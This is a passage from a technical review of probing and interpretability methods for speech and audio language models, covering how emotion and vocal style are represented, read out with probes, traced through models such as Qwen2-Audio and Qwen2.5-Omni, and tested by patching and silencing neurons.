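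Control tasks don't transfer directly to whole recordings. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, which recur, and that it's less clear how to design them for properties of sentences. Giving each recording a random emotion wouldn't work, because no test recording appears in training and the probe could only guess. One could instead give each speaker a random label and keep some of each speaker's recordings for the test. High accuracy would then show that the probe can easily learn labels by recognising voices. This control is most useful for studies whose training and test sets share speakers, because the probe could only guess the random labels of new speakers.

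Selectivity is also hard to interpret because it depends on the model as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan repeated the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Probes with two hidden layers reached 70% accuracy on the trained model but only 46% on the random one. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that the model makes words easy to tell apart.

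### Simple or powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property *z* and the hidden states *h*, which is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *z*:

I(*z*; *h*) = H(*z*) − H(*z* | *h*)

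H(*z*) is the uncertainty before seeing the hidden states and H(*z* | *h*) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second quantity is unknown, but the probe's average loss on a large test set can't fall below it, apart from sampling error. So

I(*z*; *h*) ≥ H(*z*) − average of ( −log *p* )

where *p* is the probability that the probe gives the correct label. For example, with seven equally common emotions, H(*z*) is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A probe with an average loss of 1.2 bits shows that the hidden states contain at least 1.6 bits about emotion. A better probe raises this lower bound, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, asking whether the probe found the property or learned the task is a false choice, because a probe can only learn the task if the information is there.

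Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their argument, a model's representations contain no more information about the property than its input does, because processing data can't add such information. For speech, this means the recording already contains everything about the voice that the hidden states could contain, and an ideal probe would do at least as well on the raw sound wave. The amount of information alone therefore can't show what an encoder has achieved. However, an encoder can make some information easier to extract, and a simple probe tests for this.

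To judge how much context adds, Pimentel and colleagues replace control tasks with control functions. A control function *c* strips the representation down, for instance to the identity of the word, and the gain is

G = I(*z*; *h*) − I(*z*; *c*(*h*))

For parts of speech, their estimate for the text model BERT exceeded the control in only five of eleven languages, so word identity already provided most of the information. In speech, the same calculation could measure what hidden states add about emotion beyond speaker identity. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that control tasks and control functions are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe if the control is random. The disagreement is more about what probing should measure than about which control to use.

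Belinkov describes a compromise that measures accuracy and ease together, the minimum description length. One way to compute it is to divide the labelled recordings into blocks, train a probe on the first few blocks, record its loss on the next one, and continue:

length = Σ −log₂ *p*( labels of block *i* | hidden states, probe trained on the earlier blocks )

with a fixed cost for the first block. If a property is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the total stays small. If it needs thousands of examples, the early errors make the total large, even if the final accuracy is the same.

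The choice between a linear probe and a more powerful one depends on the claim. A linear probe gives better evidence that emotion is easy to read from a layer, but if the claim is that the information is missing, the better evidence is a powerful probe that has failed to find it. Reporting both takes little extra work. Tanibata and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their probe for speech sounds and found the same best layers as with it, at the three points in training that they compared.

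### Luck in seeds, splits and layers

A random seed sets a probe's starting weights and often how the data is split. Repeating the experiment with several seeds shows how much the score depends on these choices, but changing the test speakers affects it more. In Baah-Mensah and Owusu's wav2vec 2.0 experiments on RAVDESS, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds when the test speakers were also in the training data, and 7.8 points across six groups of actors when they were not. The standard error of the six-group average is therefore roughly 7.8 / √6, or 3.2 points. A score from a single group of four actors could easily be eight points too high or too low, however many seeds the study uses.

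As well as inflating the best score, trying many layers makes false positives more likely. If 13 layers contain nothing about a property and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

assuming that the layers are independent. Dividing the threshold by 13 corrects for this but is too strict when neighbouring layers make similar errors. A permutation test allows for the similarity. The researcher shuffles the labels, runs the complete search over layers, records the best score, and repeats this perhaps 999 times. The real best score counts as significant at the 5% level if at most 49 of the shuffled searches match or beat it.

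The shuffle should move emotion labels only among recordings by the same speaker, but it should reassign diagnoses by speaker, so that all of a speaker's clips share one label. Chiu and colleagues compared 227 layers across their encoders, but with 23,603 validation recordings, chance moves each score by only about 0.2 points. Choosing the best layer therefore did little to inflate their results, unlike the overlap in speakers.

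### Predicting hidden states from properties

Passing every check shows that a property is decodable, but not how large a part it plays in the hidden states. A speaker-identity score of 95% and an emotion score of 70% aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It predicts the hidden state *h* from a list *y* of known properties:

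h ≈ B *y* + c

where B is a table of weights and c holds one constant for each number in the hidden state. The measure of error is the unexplained variance, the squared prediction errors divided by the total squared variation of the hidden states around their mean. The researchers fit the probe with all properties, remove one set, fit it again and see how much the error grows. That increase is what the set contributes beyond the others.

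A probe can decode a factor perfectly even when that factor explains little of the variation in the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 for one speaker and −3 for another, and the second is 1 for angry speech and −1 for calm speech. Ordinary probes identify both the speaker and the emotion perfectly. If all combinations are equally common, the two numbers have variances of 9 and 1, so omitting the speaker leaves 90% of the variation unexplained, while omitting the emotion leaves only 10%.

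Shen and colleagues applied the method to about 230,000 moments of audiobook speech, describing each by its acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. In wav2vec 2.0, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing speaker information from the encoding probe increased its error less than removing either acoustics or speech sounds did. In a version of the model trained further to identify speakers, the top layers contained almost entirely speaker information, although an ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from them.

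The method handles related properties better than separate probes do. Applied to RAVDESS, it could estimate what the emotion label adds once the actor, sentence, pitch and loudness are accounted for. Comparisons between sets of properties need care, because a set with more numbers or a richer description can explain more. The version Shen and colleagues used finds only linear relationships. A direction with little variance may still strongly affect the model's output, and only intervention can establish whether it does.

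### When a probe fails

As Belinkov notes, researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is absent from the hidden states or not usable there. Yeh and colleagues' results for new speakers show why this inference is risky. The linear probe that scored 54% used only the last layer of frozen wav2vec 2.0. Accuracy was 64% with a learned weighted sum of all layers, and 70% when the encoder was trained as well. These differences are uncertain because there were only 38 test speakers, but a score of 54% on one layer still does not prove that the encoder discards signs of depression.

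A failed probe is more informative if the same procedure works for another property. Suppose a probe can't detect hesitancy in 300 recordings. If it can't detect the speaker's gender from 300 recordings either, the procedure is probably at fault. If it can, the next step is to train a classifier on pauses and pitch from the same recordings. If that classifier succeeds, it would show that the labels are learnable, and that the encoder has either lost the cues or stored them in a form the probe can't decode. A more powerful probe and other ways of pooling can help distinguish these possibilities.

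If the acoustic classifier also fails, the labels may be too noisy or the recordings too few. Belinkov recommends comparing probes with an upper limit, such as the accuracy of human listeners or of a model built for the task, as well as a lower one. A probe with 55% accuracy has missed a great deal if listeners reach 90%, but very little if they reach 58%.

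## Tracing vocal style from the encoder to the model's answer

A researcher can trace tone of voice through an audio language model by fitting the same kind of probe at the encoder, the projector and the language model. They can then ask the model to describe the speaker's tone and compare its answer with the probe results.

Koduru and colleagues did this with four models. The encoder of Whisper large-v2, a transcription model, served as a baseline. The other three models were Qwen2-Audio, which answers in text; Qwen2.5-Omni, which answers in text and speech; and Chroma, which replies in a cloned voice. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Chroma's design.

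The recordings came from Expresso, a corpus that *Seamless* (2023) describes as read speech in eight styles plus improvised dialogues. Koduru and colleagues used about 10,600 clips in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated (very clearly articulated), happy, laughing, sad and whispered. They trained linear probes on three of the four speakers and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each speaker, so the probes were never tested on a voice they had been trained on. The repeated sentences did not reveal the style either.

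### Style inside the models

In all four models, probe accuracy rose from about 50% at the first encoder layer to a peak of 82% to 85% in the last third of the encoder.

| Where the probe was | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 83% (layer 24) | 82% (layer 20) | 85% (layer 22) | 85% (layer 20) |
| Projector output | – | 79% | 81% | – |
| Middle of the language model | – | 79% | 78% | Not probed |
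| Last layer of the language model | – | 79% | 74% | Not probed |

Koduru and colleagues consider the peaks close to the most that any probe could read. In support of this, probes with a hidden layer did no better than linear ones at the 19 layers tested. But a more direct comparison leaves some room for improvement, as a style classifier in *Spirit LM* (2024) was right on 92% of Expresso's original read recordings. That classifier may have had the advantage of training on the same speakers.

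The averages could also hide poor accuracy on one style. A probe that never recognised confused speech could still reach 86% if it made no other mistakes. Confused speech is the closest of the seven styles to audible uncertainty, so a separate score for it would be useful.

### Centered kernel alignment

Koduru and colleagues also compared the styles with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of hidden states are arranged in the same way. Suppose each row of *X* is the averaged hidden state for one sentence in a happy voice, and the same row of *Y* is for the same speaker whispering that sentence. After subtracting each column's mean from both tables,

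CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when sentences that lie close together in one style also lie close together in the other.

Hidden states can encode style even when CKA between styles is high. For example, suppose three sentences have the hidden states (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) in a normal voice, and whispering adds 5 to the first number, giving (5, 1), (5, 2) and (5, 3). CKA subtracts each set's mean, which makes the two sets identical, so CKA is 1. Yet a probe that uses the first number can identify every whisper. Something similar may have happened in the Whisper model, where CKA between styles never fell below 0.92 and ended at about 0.99, even as the probe became more accurate.

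A low CKA value doesn't prove that information was lost, either. At Qwen2-Audio's projector, CKA fell from about 0.95 to 0.60 while probe accuracy barely changed. This linear projector can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes how the representations of the sentences are arranged, but it normally keeps all the information.

Koduru and colleagues draw this lesson from Whisper but don't apply it to Chroma. CKA between styles stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 in Chroma's 36-layer language model. They interpret this as a complete collapse of style and so did not probe the language model, even though Whisper's final CKA was just as high.

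Results from the next part of Chroma, the backbone, are also evidence against a collapse. The backbone turns the language model's text and hidden states into codes for speech. Probe accuracy rose from 57% at its first layer to 80% at a deeper one. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the backbone reconstructs style from context. But the spoken sentences are the same in every style, so their words can't supply it. The information more likely came through the language model's hidden states, or through the reference recording of the voice to be cloned.

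### What the models say about tone

The researchers then asked the three audio language models to report what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone, giving examples such as "happy", "whispering" and "confused". They used a list of keywords to sort the answers into ten tone categories, plus "other".

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 1% | 4% | 6% |
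| Default | 54% | 67% | 29% |
| Enunciated | 47% | 52% | 37% |
| Happy | 14% | 44% | 19% |
| Laughing | 17% | 85% | 51% |
| Sad | 4% | 30% | 2% |
| Whispered | 1% | 94% | 15% |
| Average | 20% | 54% | 23% |

Koduru and colleagues compare these averages with the 14% expected from guessing, but the baseline should probably be higher. The keyword list has no category for enunciated speech, yet about half of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers for that style counted as correct. Presumably "neutral" was the right answer for both default and enunciated speech. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 29%, which is more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma scored.

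An answer could also count as wrong just because of its word choice. Qwen2.5-Omni described the sad version of a sentence about the weather as "sleepy", a reasonable description of slow, quiet speech. But word choice doesn't explain why Qwen2-Audio recognised only 1% of whispers, since "whispering" was one of the examples in the request.

### The leakage ratio

To measure whether the answers follow the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues define a leakage ratio:

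leakage = NMI(*t*, *x*) / ( NMI(*t*, *x*) + NMI(*t*, *e*) )

Here *t* is the tone category of the model's answer, *x* is the sentence and *e* is the speaking style. NMI is normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 when each determines the other. Leakage is 1 if the model's answers depend only on the sentence and 0 if they depend only on the speaking style. For example, a model that called "Go to hell!" angry and the weather sentence neutral in every style would have a leakage of 1.

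| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with the sentence | 0.234 | 0.140 | 0.254 |
| NMI with the style | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.047 |
| Leakage ratio | 97.7% | 27.2% | 84.4% |
| Leakage ratio with sentences in seven groups | 78.7% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| Sentences with the same answer in all seven styles | 30.5% | 0.6% | 19.9% |

Chroma labeled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including laughing and whispering. Qwen2-Audio labeled it as angry or disgusted in six of the seven. Qwen2.5-Omni labeled the sad version as sad and the whispered version as whispering.

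The ratio overstates the influence of the words because there are many sentences with only a few recordings each, so even random answers would appear to depend partly on the sentence. Koduru and colleagues checked this by sorting the sentences into seven groups, to match the number of styles. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma's ratio fell from 84.4% to 31.8%. This weakens their division of the models into "content-driven" and "acoustic-driven", since Chroma moves from the first category to the second. The grouped figures may understate the influence of the words, because the groups reflect shared vocabulary, and sentences with similar words can differ in emotional meaning.

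The scoring may also be flawed. The seven sentences for which no model's answer varied with style all contained explicit emotion words, such as "Happy reading!" Koduru and colleagues take this as support for the ratio. But the request also asked what the person was saying. If the answer quoted the sentence, the keyword search could have found "happy" in the quotation, whatever the model said about the voice. This would affect only sentences that contain a keyword, so it can't explain the large difference between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

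### Decodable but hardly used

Vocal style remains 78% to 80% decodable throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, but the model's answers hardly depend on it. Decodability falls from 81% to 74% in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose answers depend on style far more.

The placement of the probes may explain part of this. Koduru and colleagues took hidden states only at the positions of the incoming audio, whereas the model writes its answer at later positions. In a language model of this kind, each layer at a later position draws on the previous layer's hidden states at earlier positions. The last layer's hidden states at the audio positions therefore have no influence on the text of the answer, so style can be readable there without affecting what the model says. Style can also become less readable in the last layers without affecting the answer, if the answer's positions have already received the information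 in earlier layers.

Koduru and colleagues also tried to make Qwen2-Audio use vocal style by retraining its projector. One small classifier predicted the style from the projector's output, and another predicted which of 20 groups the sentence belonged to. They trained the projector to help the style classifier and hinder the sentence classifier. The style classifier reached 93% accuracy on held-out clips, though not on new speakers. The sentence classifier's accuracy fell as low as 14%, compared with 5% for guessing.

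The model's answers got worse after the retraining, with overall accuracy falling from 19.7% to 18.0% and recognition of laughing from 17.4% to 0.4%. The leakage ratio stayed at 98%. Koduru and colleagues conclude that no linear projector can separate style from content, because the two share dimensions in the encoder's output. But the two classifiers' scores suggest that the projector had separated them considerably. A simpler explanation is that the language model had never learned to use style in this form, since it stayed frozen and the retraining included no practice in producing answers.

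### Does learning to speak preserve style?

Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its training in speech generation. Training a model to produce expressive speech rewards keeping track of tone, unlike training it to produce only text. They argue that the comparison with Qwen2-Audio isolates this cause because the two models have nearly identical encoders and closely related language models.

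The two models differ in other ways too. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the newer model starts from the Qwen2.5 language model and trains on an additional 300 billion tokens of audio data, plus 100 billion tokens of video with sound. It is also much better at following spoken instructions, scoring 41.7 to Qwen2-Audio's 15.6 on a spoken version of IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about their answers. A model that often fails to follow instructions will also do badly when asked to describe a tone. On MELD's emotion labels, the two models score almost the same, 0.570 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.553 for Qwen2-Audio. However, a model can predict many of these labels from the words, so the similar scores don't show that the two are equally good at using tone.

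Chroma provides stronger evidence against the explanation. Koduru and colleagues treat its language model as trained only to predict text, which would explain why Chroma's answers mostly follow the words. But Chen, Chen and colleagues built the language model on Qwen2.5-Omni's Thinker and kept it frozen while they trained the rest of Chroma. FlashLabs, the company behind Chroma, specifies the 3-billion-parameter version in its model card. Chroma's language model therefore comes from the same family of speaking models as the 7-billion-parameter model that did so well. If training to speak were enough, Chroma should have done well too.

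The difference could come from the smaller size or from the way Chroma presents the recording and the request to its language model. Running the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni by itself on the same clips would help show which. The original explanation, that speech generation plays a role, remains a reasonable guess until someone tests it properly by training one model twice on the same data, with and without the task of producing speech.

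### When words and tone disagree

Expresso holds the words constant. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) varied how the words relate to the tone. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has four conditions: neutral words in an emotional voice, words and voice that match, words and voice that conflict (sarcasm from television shows), and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. They tested six models, one of which was text-only. The questions were multiple choice, so the models didn't have to produce their own word for an emotion.

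The table gives the range of accuracy across the five models that could take audio.

| Condition | Always giving the most common label | Sound alone | Sound and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.9% | 16.5–34.9% | 15.2–41.7% |
| Matching words and voice | 26.5% | 30.7–42.4% | 36.0–43.1% |
| Conflicting words and voice | 39.0% | 35.8–38.5% | 36.0–42.6% |
| No words | 32.6% | 15.7–22.7% | – |

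Because a model may favour certain answers, Chen, Guo and colleagues also calculated what each one would score if its answers had nothing to do with the recordings:

expected accuracy = Σ *pᵢ qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is how often the model gives label *i* and *qᵢ* is how often that label is correct. For neutral words with sound alone, this gives 10.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni, which actually scored 34.0%. The model does therefore get some emotion from the voice.

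Its accuracy fell to 19.8% when it also received a transcript, even though the recordings were the same and the transcript contained only neutral words that the model could already hear. This is the clearest sign in LISTEN that words can override tone, though the wording of the questions also changed slightly. The effect isn't universal, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

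For sarcasm, Chen, Guo and colleagues conclude that the models notice the conflict but misidentify the emotion, because the models often answer "ridicule" or "frustration". The accuracies provide little support for this conclusion. With sound alone, every model did worse than a rule that always gives the most common label. With the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than that rule, at 42.6%, but this condition has only 381 questions, so the margin of error is about five points.

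Much of the difference between the 34% on neutral words and Qwen2.5-Omni's 54% on Expresso comes from whispering and laughing, which sound very unlike ordinary speech. The model averaged 39% on Expresso's other five styles. It does respond to the voice, most strongly when the cues are obvious.

### Reading emotion where the answer begins

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three models a recording and a text ending in "The speaker's emotion is", then examined the language model's hidden state at the word "is", just before the answer. They did the same for the speaker's gender, the language and, with recordings of animals, the kind of animal, using 500 recordings for each.

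Instead of training a probe, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax( W_U h )

The matrix W_U normally converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies it to earlier layers to show which token would score highest if the model stopped there. A layer's information score is the share of recordings for which the correct label gets a higher probability than the other labels. Nothing is trained, so the score can't come from a powerful probe. However, the logit lens misses information encoded in a form that doesn't correspond to the model's vocabulary.

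When Qwen2-Audio's answer was chosen by comparing the probabilities of five fixed emotion labels, it was right in 64.4% of cases, averaged over three ways of asking. Guessing would give 20%, and the model did far worse when it described Expresso's styles freely. Comparing fixed labels removes the problem of vocabulary, but it doesn't always produce good results. Waheed and colleagues used the same method for seven emotions in other recordings, and the same instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio had an F1 of only 11.5%. How much tone the model seems to use depends heavily on the recordings and the question.

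The information score generally rose with depth when the models answered correctly. When they answered wrongly, it peaked at some layer and then fell, which Yang and colleagues interpret as later layers degrading information present in earlier ones. Part of this pattern arises because they sorted the recordings by the final answer, so the last layer's score has to be 100% in one group and 0% in the other. Only the height of the earlier peak can show that information about the right answer was present and then lost.

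To summarise where a model settles on an attribute, they calculate a critical layer:

critical layer = Σ *l* · *s*(*l*) / Σ *s*(*l*), with *s*(*l*) = max( 0, *I*(*l*) − 1.2/*K* )

where *I*(*l*) is the information score of layer *l* and *K* is the number of possible labels. Layers that are barely better than guessing count for nothing. In Qwen2-Audio, the critical layer was 24.4 for gender and 29.9 for emotion, with accuracies of 86.2% and 64.4%.

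Accuracy tended to be higher when the critical layer was earlier. The correlation between critical layer and accuracy was −0.75 in DeSTA2, −0.41 in Qwen-Audio and −0.49 in Qwen2-Audio. In the two Qwen models, it was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded gender, when it strengthened to about −0.9. Each correlation uses four attributes (three without gender) with three versions of the question, so there are very few independent cases. The attributes also differ in difficulty, and the models may both settle easy ones earlier and answer them more accurately. An early critical layer is therefore a weak predictor of accuracy, and there is no evidence that it causes higher accuracy.

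Yang and colleagues found firmer evidence by blocking the final word "is" from drawing on the audio positions, so that it could use only what earlier text positions had gathered. Accuracy dropped noticeably in most cases, so the models evidently retrieve much of the information directly from the audio when they are about to answer. This fits the two Qwen models' results on Expresso, since style information that stays at the audio positions affects the answer only if a later position retrieves it.

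The researchers also took the hidden state from a layer where information peaked in failed cases and added it to the hidden state five layers deeper. With the best setting, this raised DeSTA2's accuracy at naming animals by a relative 16.3%. They demonstrated this only on animal sounds, so whether it would help with emotion is unknown.

### Speech models that work in text

The influence of the words may have a cause inside the language model. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text, sometimes within a sentence. Speech appears in these sequences as discrete units, each representing a short piece of sound. The models learn only to predict the next speech unit or text token, with no training on transcription.

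Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens at the positions of the speech units. In a 3-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2, speech units dominated in roughly the first two layers, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech units again in the last few layers. For 62% of spoken words, the correct text was among the ten most probable tokens at some layer. The figure was 72% in 2,100 natural recordings. This measure is generous because a word counts if it reaches the top ten at any layer and at any moment during its pronunciation, but other words of similar frequency did so much less often.

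The model could predict words the speaker had not yet said. After the spoken words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the token "London" became readable in the middle layers. Some transcription errors were ones a listener might make, such as "line" for "lime".

The effect depended on how the model was trained. In the researchers' own versions of the Llama model, the recovery rate was 49% when they started from a trained text model and used interleaved data for a third of the training, so that written sentences continued in speech and spoken ones in text. The rate was 4% with speech and text but no interleaving, and 2% with interleaving but random starting weights. A text model trained on interleaved data apparently learns to convert speech into something like its existing representation of words.

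This would give the words an advantage in any task that the model learned mainly from text. Tone may still be present in the middle layers, because the logit lens shows only what resembles a vocabulary token, and a weary voice may change the hidden states without making the word "weary" more probable. Sternberg and colleagues left the effect on acoustic abilities to future work and did not test whether the model uses its internal transcription.

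In models that reduce speech to a short list of units, much of the tone may be lost before the language model begins. *Spirit LM* reports that a style classifier's accuracy drops from 92% to 37% when Expresso's read speech is reduced to units derived from HuBERT and then rebuilt as sound. Models like Qwen2-Audio avoid this loss because their encoders pass on full vectors instead, but they have difficulty using the style information they receive.

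For those models, the most likely explanation is that tone remains available at the audio positions while the words dominate the processing that leads to an answer. Tone would then have the most influence when the question asks about it, the cue is strong and the words don't suggest a different emotion. A hesitant caller asking about a train meets none of these conditions. The Expresso and LISTEN experiments both used direct questions about tone or emotion, so they don't show whether hesitation would change an ordinary reply. Koduru and colleagues examined only written answers, which leaves open whether Qwen2.5-Omni or Chroma uses the caller's tone to shape its own voice.

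Activation patching, which Koduru and colleagues list among the next steps, could test this account. A researcher would run the model on a normal recording of a sentence, replace the hidden states at one layer's audio positions with those from a whispered version, and see whether the answer changes. The researcher would first need to align the two recordings in time, since people rarely whisper a sentence at exactly the speed they speak it. Repeating this at each layer would show where the answer stops depending on the audio positions, which a probe can't reveal.

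## Testing whether emotion recognition depends on the units found

*Represented but Ignored* (2026), which covers a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4, applies activation patching to prosody, with contrasts such as question versus statement intonation. In the Qwen model, replacing the hidden state at the answer position in layer 26 shifted the answer, and reversing the swap shifted it the other way. The same replacement at layer 1 had almost no effect, so the shift isn't just a reaction to any disturbance.

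A probe can't replace such a test, because it can find information the model doesn't use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the hidden states for the objects, but replacing those states didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs.

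Patching replaces the whole hidden state at a position, including any information about the words and the speaker. Researchers silence or amplify much smaller units to find out which parts of a model matter for one emotion.

### Silencing and amplifying neurons

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Moonshot's Kimi-Audio and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3. Each layer of their language models contains a feed-forward block, which computes two lists of numbers, u and v, from the hidden state at one position. It then computes

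g = SiLU(u) = u / (1 + *e*^(−u))

output = W ( g ⊙ v )

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each number in g controls how much of the matching number in v gets through. Zhao and colleagues treat each such gate as a neuron and count it as active when its value is positive.

The procedure starts with labelled recordings that the model classifies correctly. For each neuron and each emotion *e*, the researchers compute the share of positions at which the neuron is active:

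P(*e*) = active positions / all positions

The researchers score every neuron for every emotion and select the top 0.5% for each one, which is still thousands of neurons in models of this size. On new recordings, they either set the selected neurons' gates to zero (ablation) or multiply them by 1 + α (steering by gain). They then compare the change in accuracy on the target emotion with the change on the other emotions, and with the effect of intervening on an equal number of random neurons, averaged over five draws.

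### Four ways to choose the neurons

Suppose a neuron is active at 50% of positions in angry speech, 30% in happy speech, and 10% each in sad and neutral speech. A second neuron is active at 96% of positions in angry speech and 95% in each of the other three. The table shows both neurons' scores for anger.

| Score | How to compute it | Selective neuron | Always-on neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | P(anger) | 0.50 | 0.96 |
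| Entropy (lower means more selective) | −Σ p(*e*) log p(*e*), where p(*e*) is P(*e*) divided by the sum over emotions | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Mean deviation | Distance between P(anger) and the average of P over all emotions | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Contrastive margin | Highest P minus second-highest P, credited only to the top emotion | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Activation probability ranks the always-on neuron highest, although that neuron's activity carries almost no information about anger. Entropy avoids that mistake but depends only on the relative sizes of the activation rates. A neuron active at 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1% of positions would also score 1.17, although silencing a neuron that is nearly always off can hardly change anything. Mean deviation can select a neuron for being unusually inactive, so the selective neuron also gets 0.15 for sadness. The contrastive margin gives it zero for every emotion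 except anger.

### What silencing did

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast, with equal numbers of recordings for each of five emotions. The models chose from five numbered options in random order, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Before any intervention, average accuracy was 46% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 57% for Kimi-Audio and 54% for Audio Flamingo 3.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after silencing. The number before the slash is for the target emotion and the number after it is for the other emotions.

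| Neurons silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (all emotions) | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Chosen by activation probability | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Chosen by entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Chosen by mean deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Chosen by contrastive margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

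With mean deviation or the contrastive margin, silencing neurons lowered recognition of the target emotion by about 11 to 15 points and barely affected recognition of the others. Silencing more neurons lowered recognition of the target further but also impaired recognition of the other emotions more, so the researchers settled on 0.5%.

Such a test can easily mislead. In Audio Flamingo 3, silencing the neurons selected by activation probability reduced average accuracy from 54% to about 19%, the level of guessing. If a researcher silenced the supposed anger neurons and tested the model only on angry speech, a loss of 35 points, against 0.1 for random neurons, would look like strong evidence that the neurons were specific to anger. Only the equal loss on the other emotions reveals that the model could no longer do the task at all.

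Random neurons are a weak control here because they differ from the selected ones in how often they are active. Zhao and colleagues also tried random neurons matched by layer and got similar results, but matching neurons by activity would be a stricter comparison.

Amplifying had much smaller effects. With the two better selectors, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 points, and accuracy on the others fell by 0.3 to 0.7. The gain on the target appeared in every combination of model and corpus.

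### Hearing anger or answering "anger"

A model can become more accurate on angry speech simply by answering "anger" more often. Because each of the five emotions was equally common, the change in overall accuracy is

( change on target + 4 × change on others ) / 5

With the contrastive margin, Qwen2.5-Omni gains (2.73 − 4 × 0.60) / 5, or less than 0.1 points, from amplification. The other two models also gain less than 0.1 points. Amplification therefore seems to have shifted the models' answers towards one emotion without making them better at recognising emotions.

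The effect of silencing partly reflects the same kind of shift. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on the target emotion but rose by 1.8 points on the others, presumably because the model wrongly answered with the target emotion less often. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. A better measure for anger would be the AUROC of the probability that the model assigns to "anger", with angry recordings as the positive cases. This would fall if the model lost information about anger, but not if it only became uniformly less likely to give that answer.

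Zhao and colleagues also tried amplification without using the correct label, which is a closer test of whether amplification can improve recognition. One method amplified the neurons for the model's own first answer, another weighted each emotion's neurons by how active they were, and a third amplified the neurons for all the emotions together. The best average gain was 1.0 points. The third method, at its strongest setting, lowered Kimi-Audio's score by about 3.2 points.

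The researchers selected neurons using only correctly classified recordings, so the emotion in the recording always matched the model's answer. A neuron that responds to angry speech would therefore get a similar score to one that promotes the answer "anger". Angry recordings that the model classified as neutral, and neutral ones it classified as angry, could help separate the two.

Even a neuron that responds to the recording may be responding to the words spoken, because none of the three corpora repeats the same sentences in every emotion. The intervention also seems to apply at every position, including those containing the list of options. Silencing a neuron that helps process the written word "anger" could therefore make the model choose that option less often, regardless of the recording. Running the experiment on the repeated sentences in Expresso, and silencing neurons only at the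 audio positions, would address both problems.

Like the Expresso and LISTEN experiments, this one used direct questions about emotion, so it doesn't show whether silencing these neurons would change the tone or content of an ordinary reply.

The effect also depends on the corpus. With the contrastive margin, silencing neurons lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 19.6 points on MELD but only 7.4 on MSP-Podcast. When the researchers chose neurons on one corpus and silenced them on another, recognition of the matching emotion often still fell most, though unevenly. The neurons for neutral speech transferred worst, perhaps because a model recognises neutral speech mainly by the absence of other emotions.

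### Twelve languages

In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to 12 languages and a fourth model, MiniCPM-o 4.5. They chose neurons separately in eight languages and kept French, German, Persian and Russian for testing.

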